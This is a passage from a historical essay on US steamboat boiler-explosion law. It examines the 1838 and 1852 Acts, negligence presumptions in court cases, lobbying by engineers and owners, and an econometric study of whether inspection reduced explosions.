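
The practical engineers of Cincinnati thought so. They complained to Congress in 1843 that the Act denied them the right of "being deemed innocent until proved guilty", which even the worst criminals had. They also cited their constitutional rights to a jury and a lawyer. Bernhardt largely accepts their reading and refers to a "prima facie guilt clause" in sections 12 and 13. (Prima facie evidence is enough to prove a point unless the other side answers it.)

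Only section 13 of the 1838 Act contains the presumption of negligence, and it applies to suits "against proprietors of steamboats" for injuries to people or property. If a boiler burst, the court had to presume that the owner or his employees had been negligent until the owner showed otherwise. The text does not extend this presumption to an engineer on trial for manslaughter, who was not being sued as a proprietor. In Taylor's case, McLean told the jury that the explosion was "not prima facie evidence against the defendant" and that the government had to prove some fault.

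The engineers were wrong to say that Congress had made an explosion proof of neglect in criminal trials, but they had other reasons to worry. Section 12 was severe, since McLean held that an engineer's ignorance was no excuse and Betts told his jury that even slight misconduct was enough to convict. A civil court could also find an owner liable by presuming that his engineer had been careless, which would damage the engineer's reputation. One of Taylor's lawyers said that many people already took an explosion as proof of neglect, regardless of the law.

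### How the presumption worked in court

In an ordinary suit, an injured passenger had to show what the crew had done wrong, even if the engineer had died and the boilers had sunk. Under section 13, he had to prove only that steam had escaped and injured him. If nobody could establish the cause, the owner lost the suit, although the same uncertainty would have protected an engineer in a criminal trial.

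*Steamboat New World et al. v. King*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in its December 1853 term, shows how much the presumption of negligence could help an injured passenger. Frederick King, a former waiter on the *New World*, was travelling free from Sacramento to San Francisco in June 1851 when a flue burst and scalded him. The boat had been competing with another steamer to reach the next landing, where 25 to 50 passengers were usually waiting. A passenger had seen the engineer run to a window ten or fifteen times to look at the boat behind.

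The owners produced evidence that a state inspector had allowed the boat 40 psi and a federal inspector 35. Two of the crew swore that the boat was carrying only 23 psi. The boat had been racing, so the Court did not believe them, and it held that the owners had failed to disprove negligence. King kept his award of $2,500. These owners could not escape liability by showing that their boat had passed inspection, although William Redfield had warned that certificates would relieve owners of responsibility.

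The Supreme Court of Louisiana reached a similar result in *Porée v. Cannon* (1859). When the *Louisiana* exploded at New Orleans in November 1849, the blast killed an enslaved man who was weighing freight at another steamboat's scales about 30 feet away. The man who claimed him as property sued for $1,000 and won $900. The defence said that electricity might have caused the explosion and that the boilers had been inspected within the previous six months. The judges thought low water was a more likely cause and held that, in any case, the defendant had not rebutted the presumption of negligence.

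The *Reindeer*, the *New World* and the *Louisiana* had all passed inspection before they exploded, which shows that passengers could take little assurance from a certificate. These cases alone do not prove inspection was worthless, since every licensed boat needed a certificate.

Langlois and colleagues say that the 1852 law removed the presumption at the owners' request. But Chase still applied it in *The Highland Light* in 1867, in a decision that also relied on the 1852 law. He treated negligence as proved in the death of William Price, a deckhand killed by escaping steam. Price's widow and son lost because they had sued the boat instead of its owners, and Chase read the two laws as allowing only passengers to sue a boat. In 1882, in *Rose v. Stephens & Condit Transp. Co.*, a federal court in New York treated a boiler explosion as evidence of negligence under a general rule that applied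 even when the injured person had no connection with the boiler's owner.

### Why few people sued

Langlois and colleagues report that victims brought few suits, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages. A part-owner's most valuable possession might be his share in the boat, which the explosion could destroy. His partners might live in several other states, and an injured immigrant travelling on deck could spend more on finding and suing them than he was likely to recover.

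Under the traditional common-law rule, a person's right to sue for an injury ended when he died. Britain changed this in 1846, and many American states later passed similar laws, but until a state did so, the family of a passenger who died might have no case. In *Porée v. Cannon*, the slaveholder could recover money because the law treated the dead man as his property, while the widow of a free worker killed at the same scales might have had no claim.

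Crew members faced another obstacle, because the common law generally did not let an employee sue his employer for an injury caused by a fellow employee. If an engineer let the water run low and a fireman was scalded as a result, the fireman might get nothing from the owner. Chase was inclined to think that section 13 overrode this rule, but he did not have to decide the point.

Langlois and colleagues also mention attitudes to lawsuits at the time. The prosecutor in Taylor's trial gave some idea of them when he complained that the explosions were appalling, "yet nobody is to blame". People who thought of an explosion as bad luck, or blamed an engineer who had died in it, had less reason to sue the owner.

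Some lawyers may not have known about the presumption. The Louisiana judges remarked that nobody had pointed out the Act to the defence lawyers when they argued the case, although the Act was by then about 20 years old. The final judgment came nine and a half years after the explosion. Many western steamboats lasted only a few years, so an owner deciding whether to replace an old boiler could expect the boat to be gone before any court made him pay.

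## Who in the industry asked for the stricter law of 1852

Steamboat owners were divided over the 1852 law. Owners on the Atlantic coast tended to oppose a stricter law. On the western rivers, where most of the explosions happened, many owners asked for one, and skilled engineers campaigned for it for most of a decade. *Gently Down the Stream* lists "opposition from steamboat owners" among the obstacles Congress overcame to pass its two steamboat laws, which is only partly right for the 1852 law.

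### Owners in the East and the West

In 1840 New York steamboat owners sent Congress a 64-page memorial on the "impolicy and injustice" of the 1838 Act. William Redfield, who had warned that certificates would make owners less responsible, contributed to it. The owners wanted back the "rights and privileges which belong to citizens engaged in navigation".

According to Bernhardt, Atlantic owners opposed the later bill, arguing that they had fewer accidents. They did have fewer, so they had less to gain than western owners from a stricter law, which would still make them pay for inspections and new equipment.

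An unnamed engineer who had been in Washington when the bill passed described the "great opposition of Mr. Vanderbilt and others" in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* (1853), presumably meaning Cornelius Vanderbilt, the New York shipowner. He wrote that its drafters had wanted to cover ferries, which he considered as dangerous to life as any other steamboat, but left them out because they thought the House would otherwise reject the bill. He supported the law and may have exaggerated the resistance, but the Act does exempt ferries and tugs. In the summer of 1853, months after the law took full effect in the East, Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* reported that most steamboats in the New York district were still not ready to comply.

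Western owners wanted a different system of inspection. Langlois and colleagues report that the owners asked the government to pay for inspection, supported licensing engineers and urged Congress to drop the presumption of negligence. Boards of trade in the western cities joined them. The St. Louis petition on steamboat accidents, now in the Papers of Abraham Lincoln, reached Congress in March 1848. A note on the back describes the signers as "Steam Boat agents", with the word "citizens" added as a correction.

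Owners wanted licensing even though it was likely to raise wages. Those who hired good engineers had been losing out to rivals who did not. If the law made every owner pay for skill, they could all raise their rates without losing trade, which Langlois and colleagues suggest as one possible motive. Another possible motive is that licensing shifted some of the cost of training and choosing engineers from the owners to the government and the engineers themselves.

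Western owners also had more to lose from the final Act, because it limited steam pressure and would slow any high-pressure boat that had been running above the limit.

### Captains, inventors and ironmasters

Captains stood to lose authority under the stricter law. Cincinnati's engineers complained that some captains had bought their posts for a few hundred dollars and then taught inexperienced engineers to keep the water low. They said that when the safety valve blew, these captains had the engineer weigh it down to avoid wasting steam.

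Under the 1852 Act, if the engineer on watch on a river boat thought that damaged machinery made it unsafe to continue, the boat was supposed to stop. The captain could still choose to go on, but he and the owners then had to pay for any resulting injury to passengers, however careful they had been. Bernhardt writes that the engineers' new power was controversial with captains and owners, but slightly overstates it by saying that engineers could overrule their captains on safety.

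Some captains supported the bill. In May 1852 Thomas Haldeman, a captain who had seen the *Knoxville* explode, wrote to John Davis, the senator in charge of the bill. Haldeman said people in the West took a strong interest in it, and he called the 1838 Act "a constant tax without the first particle of benefit". He was not a typical captain, because he was also an experienced engineer.

Inventors could gain customers from any rule that required their devices. Haldeman recommended Cadwallader Evans's safety guard, Borden's steam gauge and Faber's magnetic water gauge. He disliked a rival device by the engineer Alfred Guthrie, which used floats and alarms to display warnings such as "dangerous steam". The Act required steam gauges, and according to Langlois and colleagues, inventors received about 30 patents for them between 1850 and 1860. It also required fusible alloy on the flues, a rule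 most engineers came to resent. Bernhardt says most of them dismissed new devices as "gimcrack" and "humbug" and trusted the hydrostatic test and the gauges and valves they knew.

The Act itself best shows what ironmasters and boilermakers stood to gain or lose. It required the maker of boiler plate to stamp it with his name, the place of manufacture, the quality of the iron and whether he had hammered it. Anyone who forged a stamp could go to prison for two years. An ironmaster who sold good plate gained protection from rivals who stamped bad iron as good. Sellers of cheap iron lost part of their market, because inspectors could approve only boilers made of iron as good as that smelted with charcoal. A boilermaker who used unstamped iron in a new steamboat boiler faced a $500 penalty.

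### Engineers against "engine-drivers"

Practical engineers had learned their trade in machine shops as well as on the boats. From the 1820s they competed with men they called "engine-drivers", who had perhaps run a sawmill engine or ground bark for a tannery. W. W. Guthrie, who had built and run steamboat engines for 20 years, explained in 1853 that such men had taken over after boats with two engines became common in the West and needed more engineers. Owners hired young men without much education, who within a few months or years replaced the engineers who had taught them. The young men accepted lower wages and had a reputation for making the boat go faster, which Guthrie put down to "ignorance & recklessness".

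Simpler engines helped the newcomers. Anyone with common sense could soon learn to start and stop an engine and pump water into the boilers, and could do the job well enough until a pump failed.

Most descriptions of the engine-drivers come from engineers who were competing with them for work. The engine-drivers' own views are hard to recover, but licensing threatened their jobs. Bernhardt notes that captains had also put "strykers", assistants who tended and oiled the engine, in sole charge of it because their labor was cheap. The strykers were usually boys or Black men, and the practical engineers protested. Some newcomers wanted to become professionals and joined the senior engineers in trying to keep out the next group.

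By the early 1840s, practical engineers were forming associations that were part labour union and part craft guild. The Cincinnati engineers said theirs was the first. Its members held lectures and discussions in the engine shops and wanted to do their own experiments, but could not afford the apparatus. They admitted they could not follow the scientific books they owned, and blamed the books' "unintelligible language".

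In their petition to Congress, printed as House Document 145 in February 1843, they wrote that a quack doctor could kill only one person at a time, while an untrained engineer might kill hundreds "at a blow". Yet doctors had to study at a college, while a man could set up as an engineer after six months. They wanted a board of engineers in every port to examine candidates on boiler construction, safety-valve calculations, the hydrostatic test and morals.

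They cared much more about who ran the boiler than about new equipment for it. In 1838 one engineer had told a congressional committee that "Engineers are the inventions that your committee should test".

### The bill they helped to write

On 18 January 1844, Representative John Tibbatts of Kentucky introduced H.R. 71, a bill to amend the 1838 Act. The Cincinnati engineers' *Relative to steamboat explosions*, a 21-page supplement to their petition, is dated the same day. The bill repeats the petition's requirement that an engineer have "sufficient energy of character, good morals" and give proper attention to his duties, and both mention six years of practical experience. The engineers almost certainly supplied much of the bill's text.

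Under the bill, a man could become a chief engineer after six years on steamboats, or after two if he had served an apprenticeship building steamboat engines. An owner who employed an engineer without a certificate would pay $250 for each voyage, and the engineer would pay $100. The bill also set aside $20,000 for schools of steam engineering in Cincinnati and St. Louis.

The bill did not pass. Representative James Bowlin of Missouri reintroduced it in February 1848 as H.R. 218, and the House set it aside less than three weeks later. Congress adopted many of its ideas in 1852 but changed who would control them.

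| | Engineers' bill, 1844 | Act of 1852 |
|---|---|---|
| Who examined engineers | Five chief engineers in each port, whom certified engineers would elect after the first year | Two federal inspectors in each of 25 customs districts |
| Experience needed | Two to six years for a chief engineer | Enough to satisfy the inspectors |
| Fee for a first certificate | $10 for a chief engineer, $5 for a second engineer | $5 |
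| Who kept the fee | The board of engineers | The Treasury |
| Appeal against a refusal | None | To a supervising inspector |
| Hydrostatic test | At least twice the working pressure, for 30 minutes | One and a half times the working pressure for high-pressure boilers |
| If the engineer said the boat must stop | The officer on watch had to stop or pay $200 | The captain could go on, at his own and the owners' financial risk |
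| Presumption of negligence | Repealed | Not mentioned |

### Did the engineers want safety or less competition?

The engineers wanted safer boilers as well as better pay. Several parts of the 1844 bill would have done little or nothing for their wages, so engineers who cared only about pay would have had little reason to propose them. Captains would have had to warn the engineer before each stop so that he could lower the pressure. The weight on the safety valve would have come in at least ten pieces, so that he could take some off during the stop. An engineer who overloaded the valve would have faced a fine of up to $500, and up to ten years in prison if somebody died.

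Other parts of the bill helped established engineers more than passengers. Certified engineers would have chosen the examiners, who would have kept the fees and could have turned away competitors without appeal. A man with five years on the boats and a perfect understanding of boilers could not have become a chief engineer without also serving an apprenticeship in an engine shop.

An engineer could also sincerely believe that untrained men were dangerous while hoping to earn more once they were gone. Guthrie wrote that he had seen careful engineers "hurried into eternity" by explosions their incompetent colleagues had caused. But we can't tell from his sincerity whether a particular licensing rule kept out dangerous men or only men who worked for lower pay.

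Records of the examinations could help answer this. The 1852 Act required customs collectors to send each other the names of everyone who had been refused a licence or had lost one. If the inspectors were protecting passengers, the men they refused should have had worse accident records or given worse answers about low water. If they were protecting their friends, members of the associations would have passed more often than outsiders who gave equally good answers. It would also help to know whether engineers' wages rose, and whether explosions fell faster on passenger boats than on the ferries and tugs that the law exempted.

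The surviving evidence on whether the inspectors created a shortage of engineers is mixed. Bernhardt reports that the Louisville inspectors licensed 263 engineers and assistants in their first three months and certified 72 boats. That is more than three for each boat, so the inspectors do not seem to have created a severe shortage there, but the number of applicants they refused would be better evidence.

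He also reproduces a list of examination questions from about 1853. Two of them cover what the candidate would do first if the water was low and the boiler might be very hot, and how to make a landing safely. Engineers' mistakes in these situations killed people. But another question is whether a person can work out the height of a mountain from the temperature at which water boils there. This had nothing to do with running a steamboat, and a good engineer with little schooling might fail it. Inspectors also judged a man's character and habits, which let them refuse someone they simply disliked.

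### Guthrie and Crawford go to Washington

While Congress considered the bill that became the 1852 Act, steamboat men met in the river cities to discuss it, suggested changes and sent delegates to Washington. The delegates included Alfred Guthrie of Chicago and Benjamin Crawford of Pittsburgh, who were each president of their local engineers' association.

Guthrie had spent decades investigating boiler accidents at his own expense. He often travelled disguised as an ordinary passenger to ask engineers about their habits. Crawford, a foundryman who invented steam and farm machinery, was a good organiser and later wrote most of the safety rules issued by the new board of inspectors.

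Both men became supervising inspectors under the Act they had lobbied for, at $1,500 a year. Guthrie also had his alarm to promote. But he had begun paying for his own investigations long before the job existed, which is good evidence that he cared about explosions. The anonymous engineer who wrote to Scientific American in 1853 may have been Guthrie himself. The letter writer said he had spent a lot of time helping to pass the law, and complained that the new supervising inspector in Guthrie's district could not even stop an engine.

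Bernhardt argues that the engineers' movement shaped the reform more than the technology did. This is convincing for licensing and the choice of inspectors, since the Act required each boiler inspector to know an engineer's work from experience. It is less convincing for the Act as a whole, because much of its text deals with fire pumps, lifeboats, dangerous cargo and iron plate, which had little to do with competition between engineers.

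### What the Act required

The 1852 law had 44 sections, compared with 13 in the 1838 Act, and most of them applied only to boats carrying passengers. The president appointed nine supervising inspectors with the Senate's approval. They had to meet at least once a year to write common rules, and they checked the work of the local inspectors. In each district, the customs collector, the district judge and the supervising inspector chose one local inspector for hulls and one for boilers. The 1838 Act had required judges to appoint inspectors when an owner or captain applied.

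The new inspectors received salaries, from $200 a year in Vermont to $2,000 in New York and New Orleans, and could not legally take anything else from an owner. An inspector who knowingly signed a false certificate could go to prison for six months. An inspector who refused to issue a certificate had to put his reasons in writing. The owner could appeal to the supervising inspector, but he could not try another local board until he had fixed the problem.

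Owners still paid for inspections under the 1852 law, although Langlois and colleagues say that the government now paid instead. The change was that the owners' money went to the Treasury. A 200-ton boat owed $25 a year, compared with $15 for the three inspections that the 1838 Act required. The inspectors' salaries totalled $56,300, equal to the fees from about 2,250 boats of that size. Engineers and pilots also paid for their licences, but taxpayers probably covered part of the cost. More importantly, an inspector no longer lost money when an owner disliked his decision.

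Inspectors had to test every boiler under water pressure before its first use and once a year after that. They also had to check boats as they came and went, in case something had worn out since the test. They could take one safety valve out of the crew's control if they thought it necessary, though historians often describe this locked valve as a requirement. Invention & Technology reports that a Philadelphia committee had recommended one for every boiler some 35 years before the Act.

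To prevent low water, the Act also required boats to have a way to feed the boilers while standing still and to keep the water at least four inches above the flues, where one inch had been usual. If the water fell below three inches through anyone's fault, the engineer could be fined $100, and so could a captain who had ordered or allowed it. If the boiler then exploded, they could go to prison for up to 18 months.

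Passengers could learn much more from the new certificate than from the old one. It gave the thickness and age of the boilers, the test pressure, the highest pressure allowed and the load on each safety valve, and a copy had to hang where passengers were likely to see it. They still could not easily tell whether the engineer was keeping to the pressure limit, because the Act required a steam gauge but not one that passengers could read.

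Licensed engineers and pilots had to tell inspectors about every defect in their own boat and report serious accidents, or lose their licences. In earlier decades, steamboat men had talked much more readily about other people's boats than about their own. An engineer who reported a defect might still anger the owner who paid him, but failing to report it could now end his career.

### 110 pounds or 150?

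The 1852 Act limited boiler pressure to 110 psi. Some later accounts give 150, probably because Congress set that maximum in an 1866 amendment.

The 1852 figure applied to a new boiler 42 inches across, made of good quarter-inch iron. Inspectors had to rate other high-pressure boilers by comparing their strength with this one. The stress in the wall depends on the pressure times the diameter, so a 48-inch boiler with the same plate could carry

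110 × 42 ÷ 48 = 96 psi.

By the same calculation, a 36-inch boiler could carry 128 psi. But the Act also capped the test pressure at 165 psi and required it to be one and a half times the working pressure, so the highest working pressure for any high-pressure boiler was 110 psi (165 ÷ 1.5).

A test at 165 psi put a stress of 13,860 psi on the wall of the standard boiler, about half of what a single-riveted seam of average iron could bear. It would not harm a sound boiler, but it could burst or open one that had lost half its strength. Congress chose this test over two stricter proposals. In 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce had proposed testing at three times the working pressure, and the engineers' bill had proposed at least twice.

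### Were owners freed from the presumption of negligence?

Langlois and colleagues say that the 1852 Act removed the presumption of negligence at the owners' urging. This would have been a sensible bargain, with owners accepting stricter inspection and Congress dropping the presumption. An owner who had followed detailed rules on pressure, water and iron could argue that it was unfair to presume him careless.

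The owners may have asked for this bargain, but the Act does not contain it. Congress could easily have included it by repealing section 13 of the 1838 Act by number, as the engineers' bill proposed. That bill left the manslaughter section alone, though it was the greater danger to engineers. The 1852 Act never mentions section 13 or the presumption. It repeals only earlier laws that are inconsistent with it. It lists inspection, pilots and the employment of engineers as the subjects on which its new rules replace the old ones, and does not list lawsuits.

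Owners had one good argument that the presumption was gone. Section 30 of the new Act made them liable for passengers' injuries if someone had broken the safety rules or the boat had "known defects", so they could argue that a passenger now had to prove one of these. But a court could also treat section 30 as an additional ground for liability and still accept the presumption as evidence. Chief Justice Chase was still applying the presumption in 1867, which suggests that owners had not won what they wanted.

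Section 30 also let passengers sue a careless engineer or pilot directly. The engineers had complained for years that the law blamed them too readily. The reform gave them licences and a chance at the inspectors' jobs, but it also exposed them to these new lawsuits.

### Did Congress act in haste after the *Henry Clay*?

The steamboat *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson on 28 July 1852, after racing another boat, and at least 70 people died. The Act became law 33 days later. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law-review note, says that Congress "made great haste" because of the disaster, but it wrongly calls the fire an explosion.

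Congress had been working on the problem since at least 1840, when the Senate Committee on Commerce proposed amendments. The engineers' bill reached the House in 1844 and again in 1848. In August 1848 Davis presented another report on steamboat losses for the Senate committee. According to Bernhardt, Congress began to redraft the law in 1850. Haldeman was commenting on Davis's bill by 1 May 1852, 12 weeks before the fire. Other western steamboat men also had time to hold meetings about the bill and send delegates.

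Many boiler explosions had also kept the subject under discussion. The *George Washington* blew up on the Mississippi in January 1852 and killed between 16 and 20 people, according to US Deadly Events' *1852 — Jan 14, George Washington boiler explosion/fire*. US Deadly Events also records that about 40 people died when the *St. James* exploded on Lake Pontchartrain on 5 July.

The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* says seven boiler explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the Act. The death toll is probably too high, because the rates in Langlois and colleagues work out to 16 explosions and 238 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852. The 700 may include people who died in fires and collisions.

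The *Henry Clay* fire could still have affected the vote. The boat burned close to New York City, some of the dead were wealthy and prominent, and eastern owners had been saying their boats did not need a stricter law. The fire may have made the House less willing to accept that argument. It may also have led Congress to strengthen the rules on fire, which required pumps, hoses and a life preserver or float for every passenger. Comparing the bill as it stood in early July with the final Act would show how much changed. But the rules on boilers and licensing came out of a much longer debate, and Congress left out ferries because of opposition to the bill, not because it lacked time to consider them.

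## Whether the laws made steamboats safer

The 1852 Act created supervising inspectors, who first met on 27 October of that year, according to Bernhardt. Boiler explosions on the western rivers fell from 16 in 1852 to five in 1853. But travel on the rivers had been getting safer since the 1820s, and better pumps, gauges and iron had just come into wide use, so the law may not account for the whole drop.

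### More explosions, less risk

The number of explosions in a year depends on how dangerous the boats are and how much people travel. Langlois and colleagues separated the two by dividing explosions by person-miles, which count crew as well as passengers. They used figures that one of them, David Denault, compiled for his 1993 doctoral thesis.

In 1838, there were 14 explosions in 594 million person-miles of travel on the western rivers, or about 24 per billion person-miles. In 1852, there were 16 in 2,036 million person-miles, or 7.9 per billion. A newspaper reader would have seen slightly more explosions reported in 1852 than in 1838, even though a traveller's risk per mile had fallen by about two-thirds. In 1853, both the number and the rate fell, with five explosions in 2,295 million person-miles, or 2.2 per billion.

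So the public and the economists could both be right. Benjamin Crawford, who had lobbied for the Act and then became a supervising inspector, wrote in a letter printed in Scientific American's *Cause of Boiler Explosions* in December 1860 that disasters before the law had been "constantly on the increase". He remembered three explosions in one week that killed more than 200 people. He was counting disasters, and their number had risen. Bernhardt mistakenly writes that the number of explosions gradually declined as boilers became stronger. His graph shows the rate per person-mile, and the yearly number was higher around 1850 than in most of the 1830s.

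Multiplying the economists' rates by their traffic figures gives a whole number of explosions for every year except 1830. For that year, their traffic table repeats the passenger and crew mileage of 1828, which would mean 10.25 explosions. A figure of about 149 million person-miles gives 15 explosions and 171 deaths, and fits the traffic in 1829 and 1831. The error is therefore probably in the printed mileage, and the rate for 1830 is probably right. With that correction, the record looks like this:

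| Years | Explosions per year | Explosions per billion person-miles | Explosions per year for every 10,000 tons of boats | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–30 | 5.3 | 54 | 2.8 | 433 |
| 1831–38 | 7.9 | 21 | 1.6 | 246 |
| 1839–44 | 8.0 | 9.9 | 0.9 | 76 |
| 1845–52 | 12.9 | 8.6 | 1.0 | 99 |
| 1853–60 | 5.9 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 28 |

On a trip of 1,000 miles, the average person aboard had about a 1 in 4,100 chance of dying in an explosion in 1831–38, 1 in 10,000 in 1845–52 and 1 in 36,000 in 1853–60. Most passengers faced a lower risk than the crew, who worked next to the boilers.

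The economists' account of steady improvement is fair up to about 1840, apart from the bad years in the mid-1830s, but it doesn't fit the decade before the 1852 Act well. Between 1839–44 and 1845–52, explosions per person-mile fell only slightly, and deaths per person-mile rose by almost a third. People who complained around 1850 that steamboats were becoming deadlier were right, even by the economists' measure.

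Some of the earlier improvement also came from fuller boats, which added person-miles without making any boiler safer. Explosions per ton of boat, a measure that doesn't depend on how full the boats were, did not fall between 1839–44 and 1845–52. This measure slightly understates the improvement, because boats were also running faster and on more days of the year. Crew-miles, the miles travelled by crew members, account for the extra travel, and a boat needed roughly the same crew whether or not it was full. Explosions per crew-mile fell by only 6 or 7 percent between the two periods, and then by 72 percent after the 1852 Act.

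### The regressions

To find out whether the laws had an effect, Langlois and colleagues fitted an equation to the 36 years from 1825 to 1860. In simplified form, it is

log(explosions per person-mile) = a + b × year + c × log(average age of boats) + d × log(average load of people) + e × law,

where "law" is 0 up to 1852 and 1 from 1853 onward. The year stands for gradual improvement of every kind. Age is there because old boilers are weaker, and load because boats became more crowded. Whatever sudden change remains after 1852 goes into e.

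The estimate of e was -1.049. Because the equation uses logarithms, this means the law multiplied the explosion rate by exp(-1.049), or 0.35, so there were about 65 percent fewer explosions than the equation would otherwise have predicted. The paper's statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction of 34 to 81 percent, so the law's effect could have been modest or very large, but was unlikely to be zero if the equation is right. For deaths, the estimate was -1.755, a fall of 83 percent, with an interval of about 42 to 95 percent.

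The paper also uses a Poisson model, which suits counts of rare events. An ordinary regression on logarithms gives 1832, with two explosions, as much weight as 1852, with 16, even though one more explosion in 1832 would have raised that year's rate by half. The Poisson model also shows a fall after 1852, but the paper does not print its formula clearly enough to convert the coefficients into percentages confidently.

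The economists tested imaginary laws in 1848 and 1850, which should have appeared to work if explosions had started falling before the real law. They found no significant effect for either date. They did find significant effects for imaginary laws in 1854 and 1856, but these were weaker, as one would expect if the actual change came at the end of 1852.

They then used the 1825–51 pattern to project the explosion rate without a change. The projected number of explosions in the table is that rate multiplied by the traffic.

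| Year | Actual explosions | Projected explosions | Actual rate per billion person-miles | Projected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 5 | 22 | 2.2 | 9.5 |
| 1854 | 10 | 19 | 4.3 | 8.1 |
| 1855 | 7 | 18 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| 1856 | 3 | 17 | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| 1857 | 4 | 16 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| 1858 | 5 | 15 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| 1859 | 7 | 13 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 1860 | 6 | 10 | 2.2 | 3.7 |

There were 47 explosions over the eight years, compared with about 130 projected. Explosions in this period killed 12 people on average, so the difference is roughly 1,000 lives.

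The gap narrows from 77 percent in 1853 to 42 percent in 1860, because the projected rate keeps falling by about 12 percent a year. If that projection is right, the law mainly brought forward improvements that would have arrived by the mid-1860s. But the projection relies partly on very rapid progress in the early years, and between 1839–45 and 1846–52 the rate fell by only about 3 percent a year. Extending that slower decline also gives about 130 explosions for 1853–60, but the gap in 1860 is then about 60 percent and shows little sign of narrowing.

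### Mistakes in a first draft

Langlois and colleagues marked their 1994 paper "first draft", and it contains several slips. The most serious is in a Chow test, which checks whether two separate equations, one for each period, fit the data much better than a single equation for all 36 years. The test compares the errors that each approach leaves:

F = [(7.936 − (4.61 + 0.50)) ÷ 4] ÷ [(4.61 + 0.50) ÷ 28].

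The first number is the squared error of the single equation, and 4.61 and 0.50 are the squared errors of the two separate equations. The result is about 3.9. The paper gives 5.31, apparently because it subtracts 0.50 from 4.61 in the first bracket instead of adding it. Both results are above the significance threshold of 2.71, so the conclusion still holds.

The test is weak evidence for other reasons. It counts 1852 as after the law, though the inspectors first met in late October. It also estimates four numbers from nine years of data, and one of them implies that crowding boats made explosions far less common per person-mile, the opposite of the main result. The test does show that something changed around 1852.

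The main equation also implies that a 1 percent increase in the average load raised the explosion rate by about 4 percent, which is hard to believe. Loads grew almost every year, so the effect of crowding is hard to separate from the effect of time. The equation's estimate that safety improved by 16 percent a year, with age and load held constant, is therefore not a reliable measure of how fast boilers improved.

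The paper has two smaller errors that don't affect the argument. It reports that the main equation explains 88 percent of the variation in the explosion rate, but its other statistics imply about 82 percent. The actual explosion rates for 1854 and 1856 also differ slightly between two of its tables.

The paper seems never to have appeared in a journal, where referees might have caught these mistakes. Langlois and colleagues posted it again in 1995 with a reworded abstract and the same conclusion. Langlois (2010) still referred readers to the working paper in *Intellectual Steam*, a blog post about James Watt's patents.

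The fall after 1852 shows up even without the regressions, though. The highest rate after the law, 4.3 explosions per billion person-miles in 1854, was below the lowest rate in the 28 years before it, 5.2 in 1846. Changes in reporting are unlikely to explain this. Newspapers could miss an explosion, but after 1852 inspectors also investigated accidents, which should have made the count more complete and the law look less effective.

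### Whether the 1838 Act did anything

The economists also tested the 1838 Act and found no significant effect. They did not print the estimate, so we don't know whether it was close to zero or merely uncertain. If it was about as uncertain as the one for 1852, the Act would have had to cut explosions by nearly half for the effect to be significant, and the test could easily have missed a reduction of a third.

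A simple before-and-after comparison makes the 1838 Act look quite successful. Explosions fell from 14 in 1838 to seven in 1839, and the rate per person-mile dropped by more than half and stayed down. If we credit the 1852 Act only because explosions fell the following year, we must credit the 1838 Act too.

There are good reasons to doubt that the 1838 Act caused the fall in the explosion rate. The rate had been just as low in 1831 and 1832, before any federal law, although there were only four explosions in those two years. The fall after 1838 may have been a return to normal after several bad years. The Act also gave inspectors no standard and no strength test, so it is hard to see how they could have prevented half of all explosions within a year. The *Moselle* disaster might have made crews more careful for a while, but the data can't separate that effect from any effect of the threat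 of prison, which applied to every crew as soon as the Act passed.

### Pumps, gauges and better iron

The "doctor" pump, the glass water gauge and the wrought-iron boiler end all came into wide use in the years just before 1852. The gauge became practical only when glassmakers could make alkali-free tubes, which did not cloud in steam. Any of these improvements could have prevented explosions even without inspectors.

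If they were the main cause, explosions should have fallen as the equipment spread. The rate was about 10 explosions per billion person-miles in 1845–48, 7.5 in 1849–52 and 2.6 in 1853–56. The first drop may be a real improvement, but with only about 50 explosions in each of the first two periods, it could also be chance.

New equipment usually spreads one boat at a time. According to Langlois and colleagues, the average western steamboat was between three and three and a half years old, so better-built boilers would have taken several years to replace most of the old ones. Under the 1852 Act, inspectors were supposed to test the boilers of every passenger steamboat each year, including old, badly built ones. Annual testing could therefore produce a sudden fall in explosions, unlike a gradual change in workshop practice.

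The law also encouraged the use of these pumps, because Congress required a way to feed the boilers while the boat stood still. Owners who had not yet bought a doctor pump had to get one or find a substitute. Bernhardt records that in August 1853 the supervising inspectors adopted specifications for the pumps, including a stroke of at least six inches. The law may have reduced explosions partly by making the slowest owners adopt equipment that others already had. The pumps still needed competent engineers, and in 1859 the inspectors reported an explosion caused by misuse of a pump.

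The economists' suggestion that boats with fewer owners were safer is less convincing. The share of boats with five or more owners fell from 32 percent in 1840 to 14 percent in 1860, while the share with a single owner rose from 17 to 27 percent. But there are no figures for the years between, so it is unclear whether the change came before or after 1852. The explosion rate had also fallen during the 1830s, when ownership was being divided among more people.

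### What the inspectors changed

Langlois and colleagues think the hydrostatic test, which put each boiler under water pressure, was the most important part of the law. Crawford's letter in Scientific American reported that in the year to September 1860, the inspectors in his district, which covered Pittsburgh, Wheeling and Cincinnati, examined 205 steamboats and found 11 defective boilers. The owners repaired some and the inspectors condemned the rest. The inspectors also revoked or refused 30 licences, mostly for drinking, and reported 12 violations for prosecution.

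None of the boats they had inspected exploded that year. If the boats averaged 200 tons, the 1845–52 rate would have meant about four explosions, and the chance of none would have been about 2 percent. At the average rate for 1853–60, a year without explosions would not have been unusual. Crawford had good reason to make his district look good, but his claim is consistent with Denault's figures.

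In 1857 the supervising inspectors reported that contracts for new boilers now required the test. An owner could therefore reject a weak boiler before he paid for it. The inspectors also reported that accidents caused by defects were decreasing. In 1854 they had written that insurance companies had refused to cover uninspected steamers, so an owner who avoided inspection might have to bear the loss of his boat himself.

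Other parts of the law probably did less. It limited pressure to 110 psi, but Bernhardt finds inspectors were satisfied if they could keep crews to 170. That was above the 165 psi maximum the Act set for tests. Crews had usually run at 175 to 200, so the limit seems to have lowered pressures only a little. The Treasury also put Cadwallader Evans's safety guard, which used a fusible alloy, on hundreds of boats by 1855. Bernhardt suspects engineers kept nearly all of the guards from working.

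Better evidence would come from comparing passenger steamers with the freight boats and towboats that the law did not cover. Denault's series does not separate them, and the comparison would be imperfect because some freight boat owners asked for inspections. In 1858 the inspectors complained that newspapers blamed them when a towboat blew up.

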